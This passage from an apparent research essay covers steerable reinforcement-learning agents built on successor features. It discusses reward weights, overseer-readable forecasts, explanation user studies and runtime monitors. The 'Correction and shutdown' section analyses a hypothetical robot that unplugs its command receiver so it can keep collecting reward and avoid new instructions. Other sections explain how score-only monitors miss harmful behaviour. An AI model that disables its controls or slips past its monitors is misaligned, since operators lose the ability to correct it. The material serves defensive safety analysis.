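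Limits on the permitted weights can catch some of these errors. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) describes a way to narrow down the acceptable weights by asking people which of two outcomes they prefer. If someone prefers two coffees and no collisions to three coffees and one collision, the penalty for a collision must be larger than the weight on a coffee. Each answer rules out part of the range, and software could flag any command outside the remaining range. This would catch a wrong sign, like the one that made a language model produce text enthusiastic about arson, but not a missing feature. To address missing features, the framework includes a guided procedure for identifying which outcomes matter before anyone sets a weight.

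A base policy may also have learned the wrong goal. If the coffee was always in the same corner during training, a "coffee-seeking" policy may simply go to that corner, just as fitted weights can end up rewarding it. Generalised policy improvement (GPI) can still make good use of such a policy if its successor features are accurate. But the agent probably learned those features from the same data, so they may also predict coffee in the corner after someone has moved it. The operator would then see a high coffee score for a policy that finds none. Training with the coffee in many places addresses both errors.

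With an option keyboard, the commands that drive the robot may differ from the owner's weights, as they did in the two-door example, so a log should include both. A designer can prevent the meta-policy from issuing certain commands, such as a negative weight on distance from people. However, a sequence of permitted commands can produce behavior the operator would not want, because GPI's guarantee covers only one command at a time.

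### Correction and shutdown

An agent that acts on new weights as soon as they arrive does not necessarily accept correction, because it might still prevent the operator from sending them.

An action value is the total reward expected if the current weights apply for the rest of the run. McDonald and Gonzalez's partner, for example, trained with weights that stayed the same throughout each episode, so it never had a chance to cause or prevent a change in them. Such an agent has learned no reason either to interfere with the controls or to protect them.

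Better predictions could lead an agent to block new instructions. Suppose a robot has a weight of 1 on coffee, and its operator will give it a different job after it collects two more coffees. If it first unplugs the receiver for its commands, it can collect five. Ignoring discounting, accurate successor features give a score of 5 for unplugging the receiver and 2 for leaving it alone, so the robot unplugs it. It would have obeyed the new weights immediately, but it never receives them. Among the concerns that others have raised about maximising rewards, Skalse and colleagues mention that an AI system might disable its off-switch.

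The designer could add a feature for a working receiver and give it a fixed weight of 4. Leaving the receiver alone then scores 2 + 4 = 6, which beats 5. But if the operator later doubles the weight on coffee, leaving it alone scores 8 and unplugging it scores 10. The operator has removed the protection through an ordinary change of priorities, and couldn't tell this from the new weights. It is safer to put the receiver out of the robot's reach, or to block the robot from unplugging it whatever the score.

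Shutdown needs similar treatment. Setting every weight to zero leaves the robot's tie-breaking rule to choose its actions, and a command in words is not dependable either. When Sikchi and colleagues told their four-legged agent to "lie still", it won only two of its five comparisons. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume in their model that the human can send an "off" signal that always stops the robot, so the agent does not learn this behavior. They add that the robot must not hinder the human's ability to change its goal.

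To test whether a steerable agent accepts correction in this fuller sense, researchers would have to make the receiver part of the environment and let the agent affect it. They could then count how often the agent leaves the receiver connected under different weights, especially when it stands to lose a lot of reward from the next command. The cooking game and the navigation trials did not test this, because the agent could not affect the controls.

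## Successor features as a forecast an overseer can read

People find it hard to judge a goal from its reward function alone. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), participants had to pick reward functions that would improve an agent's behaviour, and 55% did no better than chance when they saw only the rewards. An operator about to change a robot's reward weights would rather see what the robot will do under the new weights. An agent with successor features already stores something close to this forecast, because ψ predicts how much of each feature a stored policy will collect, whatever the weights.

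Suppose a warehouse robot stands in a hall and can take a busy aisle or a quiet one. Its features are parcels delivered, close passes (times it comes within a metre of a person) and units of energy used. The first weighting is (1, −0.5, −0.2) and the second is (1, −2, −0.2). Ignoring discounting, the operator might see this:

| Action | Parcels | Close passes | Energy | Score, first weighting | Score, second weighting |
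|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy aisle | 8 | 3 | 4 | 5.7 | 1.2 |
| Quiet aisle | 6 | 1 | 5 | 4.5 | 3.0 |

The operator can also calculate the penalty at which the robot changes its route. The robot takes the busy aisle as long as the penalty for a close pass is below 1.1. Finding that threshold by trial would mean having the robot drive past people.

### Explaining a choice by its parts

Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (2019), split an agent's reward into meaningful types and have the agent learn a separate action value for each. With a weighted sum of features, each of these values is one entry of ψ times its weight. To explain why the agent prefers action a to action b, they show the difference for each type k:

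Δ_k = w_k(ψ_k(s, a) − ψ_k(s, b))

Under the first weighting, the busy aisle gains 2 on parcels and 0.2 on energy, and loses 1 on close passes. When there are many reward types, Juozapaitis and colleagues shorten the list to the fewest advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages. Here the parcel advantage alone is enough.

Juozapaitis and colleagues tried this on a simulated moon lander whose designers had added "shaping" rewards, which are extra rewards meant to speed up learning, such as one for getting closer to the pad. The decomposition showed that these rewards governed almost every decision, even near the ground, where avoiding a crash should have mattered most. It also showed that one agent predicted large positive values for penalties, which can only be negative, an error that would have been hard to notice in a single total. They traced it to the optimiser used in training.

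An engineer can't add such a forecast to an ordinary agent after training. *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (Yau, Russell and Hadfield, 2020) proves this with an agent that can take either of two routes to a reward of 2. The stored value at the start is 2 for both routes, so an overseer can't tell from it which one the agent will take. The paper's agent therefore learns a "belief map" alongside its action values. Like Dayan's successor representation, the map contains expected visits, in this case to every combination of state and action. In blackjack, one agent that had learned from a small, fixed set of moves stopped drawing cards too early because, as its map showed, it overestimated the chance of going over 21.

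### What people learn from the bars

A display of this kind usually shows one bar per reward type. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested such bars on 124 people with no training in AI. They watched an agent play a simple strategy game and, at each of 14 decisions, predicted which of four objects it would attack. After each prediction, one group saw reward bars, another saw saliency maps (which highlight the inputs that most affect the agent's estimates), a third saw both and a fourth saw neither.

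At the end, participants described how the agent made its decisions. Those who had seen both explanations did significantly better than those who had seen neither, and people with bars did better than people without them. But no group's predictions improved over the 14 decisions, and on three of them the group with both explanations was the least accurate and the group with neither was the most accurate. People with both explanations also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined.

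This result is discouraging, but participants made each prediction before they saw the bars for that decision, so the study tested whether people learn to anticipate an agent from its past forecasts. An operator with access to ψ can read the current forecast before the robot moves, which should be easier.

Later studies asked people to identify an agent's priorities. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) reports two, one with 127 people on a driving game and one with 159 people on Pacman. In both, people answered more accurately with reward bars. For one driving agent, which earned 8 for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, the success rate was 44% to 55% with the bars and 18% to 26% without them.

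An operator who has set the weights may still not know what the agent will prioritize. In Pacman, the agent trained on the unmodified rewards concentrated on ordinary pills, worth 1 each, although a ghost was worth at least 20, because the maze contains so many pills. ψ includes such quantities, which the weights leave out.

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists six works that combine reward decomposition with another kind of explanation. In one of them, Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, added short videos of what happens after the agent's chosen action and after its second choice. The table gives the share of correct answers about the priorities of three simulated drivers, from 115 people in the first study and 49 in the second:

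| What participants saw | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Selected scenes only | 0.31 | not tested |
| Videos of both outcomes | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Reward bars | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Bars and videos | 0.64 | 0.63 |

In the second study, 53% of participants ranked the combination last, although it helped them most. *ACTER* (2024) tested another kind of explanation, which showed how different actions could have prevented a failure. Users rated these explanations more highly, but diagnosed and corrected failures no better with them. Designers should therefore test whether operators can predict what the robot will do, and give little weight to whether they like the display.

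Showing only the differences between two options may not help either. Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, compared complete explanations of a policy with explanations of how it differed from a known policy. The complete explanations were generally more effective when they were the same length or shorter, and no worse when they were longer.

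### Forecasts of a policy that nobody is running

A forecast can be accurate for one policy while the agent follows another. Anderson and colleagues' agent learned its values while still making random moves, which sometimes hit friendly units. It stopped making random moves after training, but its bars still showed heavy predicted penalties for friendly damage, often even for attacks on enemies. Only eight participants, all of whom had seen the bars, pointed this out.

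Juozapaitis and colleagues found a worse case in an older method that learns to predict each reward type separately. Each part of the forecast is then correct only if the agent later pursues that type alone. The plain sum of value functions has the same flaw. In a small grid, their agent stood next to a treasure and kept walking into a wall. Its forecast for hitting the wall included the treasure and some gold, although taking the treasure ends the run. They prove that, at least when the predictions are stored in a table, they become correct if every part learns from the action that is best overall.

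Septon and colleagues used the older method. Their bars showed the numbers the agent used to choose its actions, which may be why they helped people identify its priorities. But the bars did not reliably predict what the agent would collect.

Generalised policy improvement (GPI) creates a similar gap even when every stored forecast is exact. Suppose the warehouse hall has a third exit, to a loading bay, with 9 parcels, 8 close passes and 5 units of energy. The robot has two stored policies. One is best for the second weighting and takes the quiet aisle, while the other is optimised only for parcels and goes to the loading bay.

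The robot is now one move outside the hall, and the operator sends the first weighting. Entering the hall scores 4.5 under the quiet-aisle policy and 4.0 under the loading-bay policy, so the display shows the quiet-aisle forecast of 6 parcels, 1 close pass and 5 units of energy. Once inside, the robot compares the scores again and takes the busy aisle, which neither stored policy would have chosen. It delivers 8 parcels, makes 3 close passes and uses 4 units of energy.

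The GPI theorem covers only the weighted total, which rises from 4.5 to 5.7 while the number of close passes triples. If no behaviour can deliver more than nine parcels, a guaranteed score of 4.5 still allows up to nine close passes. Barreto and colleagues noted in 2016 that the highest of several stored values is generally not the value of any single policy. The features listed for that value may therefore not describe what the agent will do. An option keyboard can make this forecast even less accurate, because its meta-policy may change the weights a moment later.

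### Errors, timing and unnamed features

The same network usually produces the forecast and picks the action, so both can share an error, as with the coffee wrongly predicted in the corner. If the network has never encountered people in the busy aisle, it may forecast zero close passes there and falsely reassure the operator. Yau and colleagues warn that a wrong forecast could lead someone to change behaviour that was fine, or to blame the wrong party after an accident. Their proof that the belief map always matches the action values applies to tables that start at zero, not to deep networks.

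A total also doesn't show when events will happen. Three close passes spread over an hour may be acceptable when three in the first minute are not. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) has the agent predict each of its next N rewards separately. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and Inam, 2025) does the same for expected outcomes, and can compare the sequences of outcomes that follow two different actions.

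The forecast covers only the listed features, and in a forward-backward agent these have no names. An overseer can still ask such an agent about a named quantity. If r is 1 in states where the robot is too close to a person and 0 elsewhere, the method's own formula estimates the discounted time spent too close under the command z:

F(s, a, z)·E[r(s)B(s)]

This works only if B can express r. On the clock-face ring, the features of 3 and 9 o'clock cancel out, so the formula would predict a total of zero visits to those two cells, even for a robot that keeps returning to one of them.

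### Forecasting the policy that acts

One remedy is to train the forecast on the agent's actual behaviour. Lin, Lam and Fern (2020) do this in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*. Their agent calculates its action values from predicted feature totals, and it keeps adjusting these predictions to match the policy that results from them. In three environments the agent performed about as well as standard agents or better, and by the end of training its predictions were close to the totals in simulated runs.

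The explanations exposed some flaws. An agent balancing a pole on a cart correctly moved away from the right-hand edge of the track, but in the mirror-image situation it moved towards the left-hand edge because it gave too much importance to the pole's angle. In a strategy game, another agent lost a base that it could have defended. Its forecast showed a benefit from defending but a larger one from attacking elsewhere, probably because it had never lost in this way during training. Lin and colleagues chose these cases themselves and did not run a user study, so it is unclear how often an operator would spot such a flaw in time.

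A universal successor-feature network has the same advantage if the agent uses only the operator's own weights to select the policy. The forecast then describes the policy the agent follows, apart from errors in the network. Applying GPI to several policies reintroduces the gap between the forecast and the policy the agent follows.

With GPI, a designer can keep the weights fixed and learn the combined policy's successor features with the same Bellman equation as before. For entering the hall, the new list would be (8, 3, 4). Each weight vector requires extra data, so this method suits a few preset weight settings better than continuously adjustable weights. The agent should not use the new list to choose its actions, because that would change its policy again and make the forecast out of date.

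Simulation is often simpler. The operator's software runs the agent many times under the new weights and counts the features, so the totals reflect every switch between policies. Amitai and colleagues' results are a reason to show some of these runs next to the totals. The stored forecast is still worth keeping for comparison. In Yau and colleagues' blackjack example, simulation showed what the badly trained agent would do, and the belief map showed the mistaken prediction that led to it.

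### Comparing forecast and outcome

The robot's software can also check the forecast while the robot is working. After k moves, the gap for each feature is

φ⁽¹⁾ + γφ⁽²⁾ + … + γ^(k−1)φ⁽ᵏ⁾ + γ^k ψ_now − ψ_start

The first terms are what the robot has collected so far, ψ_now is the forecast for its next action, and ψ_start is the original forecast. If the forecasts are exact for the policy in use, the gap averages zero. *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Unsupervised Pre-training with Successor Features* (2024) tracks a related quantity, a "value promise discrepancy", in an agent with separate policies for exploring and exploiting.

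In the warehouse, the forecast changes from (6, 1, 5) to (8, 3, 4) as soon as the robot enters the hall. The robot has collected nothing yet, so the gap equals the change in the forecast, (2, 2, −1). An alert on close passes could stop the robot before it enters the busy aisle. A monitor that checked only the weighted score would compute a gap of +1.2 and report that the robot was doing better than expected.

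The forecast and the recorded counts can also differ by chance, so the designer has to use ordinary runs to set the alert threshold. If the monitor uses the forecasts of stored policies, GPI will set off alerts whenever it switches to a better policy, and operators may start to ignore the alerts. Forecasts for the combined policy avoid this problem. The counts should also come from sensors that the robot's own network doesn't rely on, because a robot whose camera misses people will both predict and record too few close passes.
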